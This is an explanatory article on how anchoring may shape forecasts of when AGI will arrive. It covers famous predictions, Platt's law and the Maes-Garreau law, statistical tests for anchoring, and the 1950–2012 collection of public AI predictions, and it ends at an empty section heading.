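# Anchoring in forecasts of when AGI will arrive

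## What it means for an AGI forecast to be anchored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Since 1950, people have been guessing when it will arrive. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked one of its senior researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when to expect human-level AI. According to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about her report, the answer was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

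A date like hers can be a conclusion from evidence about computers, budgets and research. It can also come, in whole or in part, from a number the forecaster had already seen, such as a famous prediction, a round year like 2050, or a customary distance like "thirty years from now". Psychologists call the influence of such a number anchoring. The amount of anchoring in AGI forecasts matters most when the forecasts agree. If forty researchers each reach the 2040s on their own, their forecasts are roughly forty pieces of evidence, but if they all read the same book and shifted its date a little, the forecasts are closer to one piece.

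If n forecasters are equally good and each pair of their errors has correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) forecasters with independent errors. For a hundred forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pointed out in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people trust a prediction more when its inputs agree, and that inputs agree most when they are redundant. Redundancy therefore raises people's confidence even as it lowers accuracy.

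### Medians, dates and horizons

A full forecast spreads probability over years. Cotra, for example, gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The figure that people quote and plot is the median, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Nobody could compute an average date from Cotra's numbers, because a little over a fifth of her probability lay after 2100 or on "never", but the median doesn't depend on how that remainder is distributed.

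Forecasts with the same median can also give very different probabilities to earlier and later dates. Someone who gave 1% by 2031 and 99% by 2070 could share Cotra's median of 2052 and still disagree with her about much of what a planner would want to know.

Most older predictions came without probabilities, so anyone who wants to compare them has to choose a median for each. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) did this for 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI*. When a prediction gave a range, they used the midpoint, rounded down. They also had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" described a range or only its end.

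A forecast phrased as "within thirty years" sets a later deadline each time it is repeated. Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, uses that phrase in its abstract to predict the means to create superhuman intelligence. To avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave dates in the body of the talk, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In a note added ten years later, and reprinted in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he said the range still seemed reasonable to him. It was then 2–27 years away, down from 12–37. Had he repeated "within thirty years" instead, his deadline would have moved from 2023 to 2033.

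A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the day someone makes the forecast and the date it names. On that day, either the date or the horizon is enough to work out the other. A later forecast, by the same person or anyone else, can repeat the original date or the original horizon, but not both.

### The wheel of fortune

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from the same 1974 article. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages they were unlikely to know, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Each subject had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, and then move up or down from it to an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in a group that started from 10 and 45% in a group that started from 65.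 Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman used "anchoring" to mean that "different starting points yield different estimates, which are biased toward the initial values".

The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the two medians were 20 points apart, so the answers moved a bit more than a third as much as the wheel did. On the simplest reading, both groups averaged a private guess of about 34% with the wheel's number, giving the wheel's number 36% of the weight. The experiment doesn't prove that people literally average, but the weight is a useful measure of an anchor's strength.

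People can anchor on a number they come up with themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upward by far too little. An AGI forecaster who starts from a half-finished calculation, or from a first feeling that thirty years sounds about right, could likewise adjust too little.

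Anchoring narrows a forecast's range as well as shifting its median. When researchers asked people for a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value fell outside it in about 30% of cases. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to people starting from their best estimate and adjusting too little in either direction. So an AGI forecast may have a sensible median and still give too little probability to early or late arrival.

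Subjects in the wheel-of-fortune experiment had watched the wheel spin, so they had every reason to ignore its number. But a well-known date for AGI is somebody's considered opinion, and a forecaster who shifts toward it may be giving that opinion the weight it deserves. "Anchoring" here means the pull of a number the forecaster has already seen, whether or not the number carries information, and it leaves open the harder question of whether the pull is a mistake.

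### The dates that everyone knows

A few predictions are famous enough to anchor other people's forecasts, but they are worth checking in the original because the famous version is often wrong. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the sources of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that Minsky vehemently denied saying it.

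The oldest date comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) and is for passing a test of conversation. Armstrong and Sotala summarize the prediction as a 30% pass rate by 2000. The forecast does not cover machines doing people's jobs.

Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did talk about jobs. People usually cite his "within twenty years" forecast from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in either 1980 or 1985. Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as jobs in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level AI at all.

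The two dates given by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil are probably the best known. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him on both, and adds that Kurzweil scored his own past predictions at 86% accurate while some independent estimates were much lower. How much weight his dates deserve depends partly on which estimate is right. The newest forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Its title names the year they thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later, and they have since revised their dates.

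| Who | Made in | Claim | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | In "about fifty years' time", an average questioner will have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes | about 50 years (2000) |
| Herbert Simon | 1960, reprinted 1965 | Machines will have the technical ability to do all the work people do "within twenty years" | up to 20 years (1980 or 1985) |
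| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, with surprise if it comes before 2005 or after 2030 | 12 to 37 years |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | An AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029 | 30 years |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | By 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billion-fold by merging with AI | 40 years |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI automates AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year | about 2 years |

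Each row describes a slightly different event. Someone who says "2029, like Kurzweil" or "2045, like Kurzweil" is using his year, but may well be predicting a different kind of machine.

### Platt's law and the Maes-Garreau law

Platt's law is a folk rule about where AGI dates come from. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) states it as "any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years out" from when someone makes it. Yudkowsky credits the generalization to the writer Charles Platt and points to a talk by Vernor Vinge. In Vinge's account, Platt remarked that AI enthusiasts "have been making claims like this for the last thirty years", which refers to how long they had been making the claims. Vinge's own claim did concern the next thirty years, and the rule seems to have combined the two figures. Vinge's reprint gives the source of Platt's remark as a private communication.

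The number in the rule also varies. Armstrong and Sotala give it as "fifteen to twenty-five years" and repeat the usual explanation, that such a date makes the forecaster's work look relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. Vinge's talk fits both versions, since its abstract gives thirty years and the midpoint of his range, 2017, was twenty-four years away.

Yudkowsky was criticizing Cotra's report, whose median of 2052 (he gives it as 2050) lay about thirty years ahead. He suspected that its adjustable parameters, especially the one for progress in algorithms, had made it easy to arrive at that figure. He also gave the best counterargument, which is that a sound method might point to 2050 whatever year someone tried it, and Cotra's team might have been the first to write it up, in 2020. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, argued in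 *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the comparison with Platt's law did little to undermine the report. He was right on that narrow point, because a thirty-year horizon in a single forecast is only a reason to look harder at how the forecaster got there.

The Maes-Garreau law is the claim that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before their own deaths. It comes from a 1993 talk in Linz by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who had collected public predictions that people would soon download their minds into computers. She plotted the predicted dates against the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, and according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every predictor. Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data. Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, named the law in 2007 after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had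 noted the same hope in his book *Radical Evolution*.

Kelly's own version, in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, is weaker than the folk version. It says only that "most favorable predictions about future technology" will fall within the predictor's lifetime. Even for that, his evidence is thin. About half of the predictions he gathered put the Singularity (Vinge's word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence) before the predictor's death, assuming everyone lives to 100. Armstrong and Sotala tested the two folk rules on their collection of predictions and found weak support for a preferred horizon and none for the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI.

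The Maes-Garreau law would be hard to detect even if it were true. Each person would stick to one date for life. But if the people making predictions were always about 45 and expected to live to 80, then as a group they would place AGI thirty-five years away in every decade, and an observer would report a version of Platt's law.

### Three explanations for a date

Leaving deathbeds aside, three hypotheses compete to explain the dates that people give.

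Under the fixed-date hypothesis, forecasters keep predicting the same calendar year. For example, forecasts made in 2005, 2015 and 2025 would all give 2045, so the horizon would shorten by a year every year. Kurzweil has followed this pattern, predicting 2029 since 1999.

Under the fixed-horizon hypothesis, forecasters anchor on a number of years until AGI, so the year they predict moves one year later for every year that passes, a pattern known as Platt's law.

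Under the evidence hypothesis, forecasters change their date when they learn something new, in the direction and by roughly the amount that the new information warrants. Cotra looks like an example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she had moved from the 2050s to 2040 by 2022, which changed both her date and her horizon. But a forecaster whose colleagues all shortened their timelines that year might have just followed them, and it is hard to tell from outside whether evidence or colleagues caused the change. A steady date is ambiguous too, since a forecaster with a good model who saw no surprises would have no reason to change it.

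A few forecasts from one person are rarely enough to show whether that person is anchored. Muehlhauser traced the forecasts of the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1959 guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, in 1962 named 1978, and in 1970 put an "ultraintelligent machine" at about 1994, give or take ten years. Good hardly moved his date between 1959 and 1962, as if it were fixed. Across all three forecasts, his horizon was 20, 16 and 24 years, which is close to Platt's law with a shorter horizon. The sixteen-year jump by 1970 is also what one would expect from someone who had watched a decade of AI research go more slowly than he had hoped.

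One forecast can combine all three influences. For example, a hypothetical forecaster in 2025 might have evidence that, considered alone, points to 2035. She gives that date half the weight, 30% to a feeling that AGI is thirty years away (2055), and 20% to Kurzweil's 2045. The weighted average puts her median at 2043. An observer might conclude that she had copied Kurzweil because 2043 is close to 2045, even though his date had the least weight of the three.

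## How to tell an anchored forecast from an informed one

An analyst can't tell which influence produced a single date, like the hypothetical forecaster's 2043. Many forecasts, or several from the same person, provide more evidence. The analyst can check whether the dates move with the calendar or cluster on particular years, whether one revision predicts the next, and whether forecasters react to news. All of these checks can also flag a forecaster who has done nothing wrong.

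### Does the date move with the calendar?

We can fit the line Y = a + bS to a collection of forecasts, where S is the year someone makes a forecast and Y is the year they predict AGI will arrive. The slope b should be 0 under the fixed-date hypothesis and 1 under the fixed-horizon hypothesis.

Suppose forecasts made in 2000, 2010 and 2020 predict AGI in 2040, 2042 and 2047. The average forecast year is 2010 and the average predicted date is 2043, so the slope of predicted date against forecast year is (−10 × −3 + 0 × −1 + 10 × 4) / (100 + 0 + 100) = 0.35. Forecasters who gave 65% of the weight to a fixed date and 35% to a fixed horizon would produce this slope, but so would forecasters with no anchor who found that progress was slightly slower than they had expected.

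The estimate is also noisy. If an analyst has fifty forecasts, with standard deviations of 25 years for the horizon and 5 years for the date of the forecast, the standard error of the slope is 25 / (5 × √50), or about 0.7, so an estimate of 1 is compatible with a true slope of 0. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a public prediction and its horizon, which is consistent with a fixed horizon, but AI Impacts drew no conclusion about the long run because most of those predictions came from the last decade or two.

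The test's main bias is that nobody predicts AGI for a year that has already passed, and a larger sample wouldn't fix it. Suppose a group of forecasters never change their minds, and their dates are spread evenly from 2000 to 2060. In 2000 their average date is 2030. By 2020 everyone whose date was before 2020 has dropped out, and the average among the rest is 2040. By 2040 it is 2050. The slope is 0.5 even though nobody has changed their mind. If the number of forecasters fell exponentially with later dates, the slope would be exactly 1, and the group would appear to follow Platt's law perfectly.

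The slope of predicted date against forecast year should be compared with slopes from shuffled data, not with 0. Each of many shuffles randomly reassigns the predicted dates among the forecast years, and only shuffles that leave every date in the future are kept. If the actual slope is well above the shuffled ones, later forecasters chose later dates for some reason beyond having to name a date still in the future.

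Predicted arrival dates can move back about a year for every year that passes, giving a slope near 1, even if no forecaster is attached to a particular number of years. In his review of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive generally place it 10 to 50 years away. Less than ten years feels too soon without a clear path, and more than fifty feels overconfident unless the forecaster has specific obstacles in mind. If forecasters in every decade picked evenly from that range, their median would always be thirty years away, even if none of them had heard of Platt's law. Muehlhauser proposed collecting old forecasts of intercontinental missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers as a comparison. If those also sat 10 to 50 years out, the pattern would reflect how people guess about the distant future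 and would be little evidence of anything particular to AI researchers.

### Round years and famous years

Whipple's index is demographers' standard measure of how many people round their age in a census. It is the share of reported ages that end in 0 or 5, divided by the 20% expected if all final digits were equally common, and multiplied by 100. An index of 100 means no preference for round ages, and 500 means everyone reported one. The United Nations classifies data with an index above 175 as very rough.

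The same calculation works for AGI dates. If 33 out of 60 forecasters name a year ending in 0 or 5, the share is 55% and the index is 275. Some of them would have named such a year without rounding. If a fraction r of forecasters round and the years named by the rest are spread evenly over the final digits, then r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.55, so about 44% of the group rounded.

The 20% baseline for round years is only right if the forecasts cover whole decades. The census version uses ages 23 to 62 so each final digit comes up four times. If almost all the forecasts fall between 2027 and 2032, only one year in six is round.

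Rounding is mostly harmless. A forecaster who works out 2043 and reports 2045 has moved the estimate by only two years and sensibly avoided implying that it was accurate to the year. Clustering on round years matters more when people think in coarse units. Someone who says 2050 to mean "the middle of the century" may not have worked out an estimate at all.

People also round their horizons, and whether Whipple's index detects this depends on the year of the forecast. In 2025, "twenty years from now" meant 2045, which is a round horizon, a round year and Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, so nobody could tell from the answer which of the three the speaker had in mind. In 2026 the same phrase means 2046, which the index doesn't count as round. Surveys taken in years that don't end in 0 or 5 are therefore more informative, and it's worth calculating the index for horizons as well as dates.

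An excess of answers at 2050 may just reflect rounding, and an excess at 2045 may reflect rounding, Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity that year, or both. An excess at 2029 is better evidence that people have a famous prediction in mind, because 2029 is not a multiple of five. Whipple's index would miss it, since it only measures heaping on numbers that end in 0 or 5. Similarly, in China's 1990 census, ages among Han Chinese piled up at 38, 50, 62 and 74, which matched births in the Year of the Dragon, and only one of those ages ends in 0 or 5.

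One way to test for the influence of Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is to compare how many people name that year with how many name the years next to it. Suppose 7 people name 2028, 18 name 2029 and 20 name 2030. The fairer comparison is with 2028, because the count for 2030 includes people who rounded. If 2028 and 2029 were equally attractive, 18 or more of those 25 people would choose 2029 by chance about 2% of the time.

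Even a forecast of a specific year, such as 2029, can be anchored. A person could have reached 2029 by saying "ten years" in 2019 or "five years" in 2024. Somebody who expects AGI "this decade" might write 2029 because it is the decade's last year.

### Can you predict the next revision?

If you expect to raise your probability of something next month, you should raise it today. So for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, a rational forecaster's probability p should have an expected change of zero:

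E[p(t+1), given everything known at time t] = p(t)

Nordhaus (1987) argues in *Forecasting Efficiency* that revisions to a forecast should be uncorrelated with past revisions. The test is to regress each revision on the previous one, which should give a coefficient of 0. A positive coefficient means that forecasters tend to follow one move with another in the same direction, as people do when they anchor on their own last answer. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and the correlation was positive in 50 of them. AGI forecasters probably also revise in the same direction to some extent.

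Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, describe a forecaster who knows the best forecast but dislikes large changes, and so moves only halfway there with each revision. If new evidence justifies raising the probability of AGI by 2040 from 30% to 50%, and no further news arrives, this forecaster says 40%, then 45%, then 47.5%. The revisions are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, so c is 0.5, and anyone who saw the first could have predicted the others. Wilkinson and Ferro also extend Nordhaus's condition from single numbers to probability distributions, which suits AGI forecasts, since the better ones are distributions.

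It matters whose revisions an analyst uses. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a related test that regresses forecast errors on earlier revisions:

actual outcome − forecast = a + β × (forecast − previous forecast)

If β is positive, the forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. In a simple model where they give new information weight G, β equals (1 − G)/G, so a β of 1 means they gave the news half the weight it deserved. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of this underreaction among professional forecasters and others. But in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) applied the same method to individual forecasters and found that they typically overreacted, even though the consensus underreacted.

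A group's average forecast can look anchored even when every member updates as soon as they get new information. Suppose ten experts each learn about a breakthrough in a different month, and each immediately moves their date five years earlier. The group's average then moves half a year earlier every month for ten months. Records of individual forecasters are therefore much more useful than a published median for detecting anchoring. The regression with β also needs forecast errors, which nobody can calculate for AGI until it arrives. They can be calculated for intermediate questions, such as when an AI will reach some score on a benchmark.

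Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the martingale condition applies only to the average of a forecaster's possible future beliefs. The most likely change can still be predictable. His main example is a question about whether something will happen before a deadline.

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't yet. A forecaster who is certain that the hazard is 3.5% a year gives AGI a 51% chance of arriving within twenty years, because 1 − 0.965^20 = 0.51. If it hasn't arrived a year later, nineteen years remain and the probability of AGI by the same date is 49%. There was also a 3.5% chance that AGI would arrive that year and the probability would rise to 100%, so the average over the two cases is still 51%. After ten years without AGI, the probability is down to 30%. Every revision was downward and predictable,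 and the forecaster was right to make each one. The record shows only the small declines, without the rare large jump that balances them, because it ends before AGI arrives.

Lewis argues that the effect extends beyond deadlines. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely should expect most new evidence to support it, and so should expect frequent small moves up and occasional large moves down. He recommends judging forecasters by whether the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. This requires many questions, and AGI arrival is only one. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) dealt with a milder version of this problem by pooling revisions from several events, because a handful of forecasts for one event makes a weak test. Researchers could do the same with AI milestones, but a single surprising model may move the forecasts for all of them,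 so twenty milestones would provide less evidence than twenty independent events.

The size of revisions is also informative. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty, on average. Someone who goes from 40% to 60%, back to 40% and up to 60% again has a movement of 0.12 and is exactly as uncertain as at the start, which suggests overreaction to headlines. An anchored forecaster would show too little movement, but the rational forecaster with the 3.5% hazard does too. Over the ten years in which that forecaster's probability falls from 51% to 30%, uncertainty falls by 0.04 and movement is only about 0.004. As before, the difference is explained by the missing jump to 100%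 that would occur if AGI arrived.

### Do forecasts move when there is news?

An informed forecaster should respond to surprises. To test this, pick the dates of important news, such as the release of a much better model, and calculate

D = average revision in periods with news − average revision in other periods

Suppose someone records a forecasting group's median every week for fifty weeks, five of which include a major release. The median moves an average of 0.8 years earlier in those five weeks and 0.1 years earlier in the other 45, so the difference, D, is 0.7 years. They can test whether that could be luck by recalculating D for five randomly chosen weeks, thousands of times. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses placebo dates in this way to study changes in US Treasury yields around model releases. It also examines shifts in AGI forecasts around those releases.

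One way to tell an anchored forecast from an informed one is to compare how it changes after surprising news and in quiet weeks. A forecaster anchored to a fixed date never revises it, while one anchored to a fixed horizon, such as ten years away, moves the date a week later every week, regardless of the news. An informed forecaster's date moves noticeably after surprises and usually slips a little later in quiet weeks, since a week without AGI is weak evidence that it is further away. Forecasting platforms pass at least a rough version of this test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, says that they often shorten their timelines rapidly after major releases.

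Big surprises should also have bigger effects than small ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tested this in the stock market by comparing 29 model releases by leading developers with 36 by others. In all three time windows it used, companies with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure by more around the leading developers' releases. A similar comparison for AGI forecasts would be harder to explain away than a simple before-and-after difference.

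It is hard to decide when the news happened. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after people had seen adoption data and outside analyses. The market reacted almost immediately to another Chinese model, Kimi K3. A study of only the day after R1's release would have concluded that investors ignored it. But an analyst who chooses the date after looking at the prices will nearly always find a reaction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* lists R1 twice, once for the release and once for the day the US market noticed it.

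It's hard to say what forecasters learned from DeepSeek's release of R1. Part of the reaction concerned claims about how cheaply DeepSeek had trained it, and forecasters might weigh cost and capability differently. A forecaster who had expected a release that good would have no reason to revise. The clearest evidence would come from forecasters who had recorded a prediction of a benchmark score in advance. An analyst could then measure the gap between the actual and predicted scores and regress the change in their AGI dates on it.

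A forecaster who changes their date in response to news may still be anchored. Someone who gives half the weight to Kurzweil's date will revise only half as much as the news warrants. Detecting this requires knowing how much the news should have changed the forecast, which is usually what people disagree about. A forecaster who copies the crowd will also seem to respond to news whenever the crowd does.

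Muehlhauser tried this test informally in conversation. He sometimes got a person to identify an apparent reason for their timeline, such as a view on how to extrapolate progress from the decades when AI received little funding. When he seemed to change the person's mind about that reason, their timeline rarely moved. He concluded that the reasons people gave might not have influenced their timelines, and that the same could be true of his own.

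### When a constant horizon is rational

The forecaster who is certain of a 3.5% annual hazard has a median horizon of about 20 years, since 0.965^20 is just under one half. If AGI has not arrived a year later, the hazard is still 3.5% and the median is still about 20 years away. This forecaster would be right to keep saying "twenty years" indefinitely, just as a physicist gives a radioactive atom the same half-life however long it has survived. The slope in the first test would be exactly 1.

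A forecast with a constant 3.5% annual hazard follows the martingale rule, even though its expected date usually moves later. The average wait is about 28.6 years. Each year there is a 96.5% chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the expected date moves one year later, and a 3.5% chance that AGI arrives about 27.6 years before the expected date, so the expected change is zero.

Nobody knows the hazard for AGI, so a forecaster should learn about it from each year that passes without AGI. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 7% or 1% a year. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived after n years is half of 0.93^n plus half of 0.99^n, which falls below one half in the twenty-third year. Twenty years without AGI would have a 23% chance if the hazard were 7% and an 82% chance if it were 1%, so by Bayes' rule, twenty such years would lower the probability of the higher hazard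 from 50% to 22%.

| Year, if AGI has not arrived | Probability that the hazard is 7% | Chance of AGI in the next year | Median horizon | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 4.0% | 23 years | 2049 |
| 2036 | 35% | 3.1% | 33 years | 2069 |
| 2046 | 22% | 2.3% | 46 years | 2092 |
| 2056 | 13% | 1.8% | 56 years | 2112 |

The median date moves a little over two years later for every year that passes. So for someone whose only evidence is that AGI hasn't happened, the right slope can be well above 1, and a slope of 1 would mean they weren't learning enough from the delay.

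The result doesn't depend on the choice of 7% and 1%. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains an approach that treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/(n + 2) for the next trial after n failures. The median wait is then n + 1 years. A forecaster who started counting in 1956, around when AI became a field, would have put the median 21 years away in 1976 and 71 years away in 2026. Open Philanthropy found severe problems with using Laplace's rule for AGI and replaced it with a broader family of rules. One problem is that the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whether a trial lasts a day or thirty years. Even without Laplace's rule, any forecaster who assumes a constant chance but is unsure of its value will lower their estimate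 as failures accumulate.

If people keep a constant horizon, they must be getting good news or following a habit. In the example, a year without AGI favors the lower hazard by a factor of 0.99/0.93, or about 1.06. To keep the median at 23 years, each year's research results only have to be about 6% more likely under the higher hazard than under the lower one, and a typical year in AI could easily have provided that. It would be suspicious, though, if the news offset the delay so exactly that the horizon stayed the same in good decades and bad ones. A forecaster who kept a constant horizon because of good news should have lengthened it when the field was stuck.

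### Agreement without anchoring

Forecasts can cluster because people share evidence. If forty researchers look at the same chart of computing costs, and it points to 2040, most will name a year near 2040 without having seen each other's answers. Their answers will differ a bit because they also have separate information and use their own judgment. Someone who saw only the forty dates could easily mistake the cluster for anchoring on a famous number.

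Confusing reliance on the same chart with anchoring on 2040 makes little difference to how much evidence the forty dates provide, because the errors are shared either way. But the two groups should react differently to new evidence. If computing costs stop falling, people who relied on the chart should move their dates later, while people anchored on 2040 will keep theirs. Checking how people react to news is therefore more useful here than counting how many chose the same year.

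The influence of shared evidence is hard to separate from that of famous dates, because the dates came partly from the same evidence. Muehlhauser noted that simple extrapolations of computer hardware agreed closely with expert opinion in 2016. But the best-known extrapolations, by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, had circulated for a long time, and he thought they might have strongly influenced experts' answers over the previous fifteen years or so. The agreement between the extrapolations and expert opinion was therefore weaker confirmation than it seemed.

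A canonical date can still deserve some weight. Suppose a forecaster's own analysis gives 2040 with a standard error of 10 years, and she treats Kurzweil's 2029 as an independent estimate with a standard error of 20 years. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error, which gives 80% to her own date and 20% to his. She should therefore move to about 2038, and this two-year shift is not a bias.

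If her analysis used the same hardware trends as his, though, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct weight on Kurzweil's date in this example is zero, because his estimate adds no information to hers. She should stay at 2040. The same two-year shift can therefore be good reasoning or double counting, depending on where her own number came from, and readers can't tell which from the forecast alone.

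A date can also become informative because people act on it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became an industry roadmap. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. If AI companies plan their spending around a particular year for AGI, forecasters have a reason to move their estimates toward that year, even if it began as a guess.

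## Public predictions collected since 1950

Testing whether forecasters favor a particular horizon or year requires many dated forecasts made over a long period. The main collection of public predictions comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then known as the Singularity Institute. It paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950, and by 2012 they had 257. Many commonly quoted statistics about old AI predictions come from this list, including those used to support the claim that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away.

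### How 257 statements became 95 dates

Wang and Potter counted a broad range of statements as predictions, including an argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 entries in their list contain a usable estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, and very few of those give a year by which its arrival is 50% likely. Armstrong and Sotala needed one date for each, so Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, read the statements and assigned each a "median" year. If a group of experts had answered, he used the middle expert's date. If someone had predicted only superintelligence, or something a bit short of human-level AI, he did not adjust the date, because the list had about as many predictions of one kind as of the other.

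Every number in the analysis depends on Armstrong's reading of the predictions. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he published the list in two versions, one without his medians, and asked anyone making their own estimates to use that version and settle their rules beforehand. This was a sensible precaution against anchoring on his numbers. The list included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by.

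The rule of coding a range as its midpoint can create a horizon that nobody predicted. If someone said in 2000 that AI would arrive "within thirty years", a coder who reads this as a range from 2000 to 2030 records 2015, a horizon of 15 years. "Within forty years" becomes 20, and "within fifty years" becomes 25. Forecasts of thirty, forty or fifty years would then look like the cluster at 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala reported. The rule can also create round years. "During this century" becomes 2050 if the coder takes the range to be 2001 to 2100.

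The midpoint rule handles wide ranges poorly. Muehlhauser found a 1977 article in which John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, guessed that AI would take "five to 500 years". The rule would turn this into a forecast of 2229, even though McCarthy was admitting that he did not know when AI would arrive.

Armstrong did not apply the rule blindly, and the midpoint is the right median for a speaker who is sure AGI will arrive by the deadline and has no idea when before then. But a speaker who means "probably by then" has a median close to the end of the range. Armstrong and Sotala don't say how many of their 95 dates are midpoints, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of the cluster the rule produced.

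AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* codes the same kind of statement differently. For each one, its researchers recorded the year from which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, the last year for which the speaker implied that it was less likely than not, or both. "In about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "I disagree that we will have it in 2050" gives 2050 for the second only. This method avoids midpoints but introduces a different distortion, because the recorded year is often a deadline. The dataset records 3000 for someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, and 2060 for someone who expects it in 2020 but was asked about 2060.

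AI Impacts applied both codings to the same edited list of predictions. Armstrong's coding had a median of 2030 and a mean of 2046, while the more-likely-than-not dates had a median of 2037 and a mean of 2067. The seven-year gap between the medians comes entirely from how people read the predictions, and it is large compared with the ten-year band in which forecasters supposedly cluster.

### The cluster around twenty years

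The first analysis of the data was a blog post, Armstrong (2012), *AI timeline predictions*. Armstrong checked the stereotype that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away and found that 15 to 25 years fit the histogram better. After he excluded twelve predictions more than 75 years ahead, 40% fell in that range. In the paper that followed, 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

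Muehlhauser suggests that people with no idea when AGI will arrive pick something between 10 and 50 years, which gives a rough benchmark for predictions made without a preference for twenty years. If people chose evenly among those 41 horizons, 27% would land in an 11-year band like 15 to 25. The observed 40% of 83 predictions is about 2.7 standard errors higher. That figure overstates the evidence for a preference, because Armstrong chose the band after seeing the histogram, several people appear more than once, and an unknown number of the dates are midpoints.

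Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. The horizons of these predictions had much the same distribution as those of the others. In the blog post, Armstrong argued that modern forecasters were probably making the same errors as their mistaken predecessors, because well-informed forecasters would be extraordinarily unlikely to reproduce the same distribution.

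The argument is somewhat persuasive, but fifteen predictions are too few to establish a resemblance precisely. If 36% of them were in the band, the standard error would be about 12 percentage points, and the data would be compatible with a true share of 25% or 50%. A constant horizon also doesn't prove a constant error, since a constant hazard rate would produce the same horizon.

### The column that did not list experts

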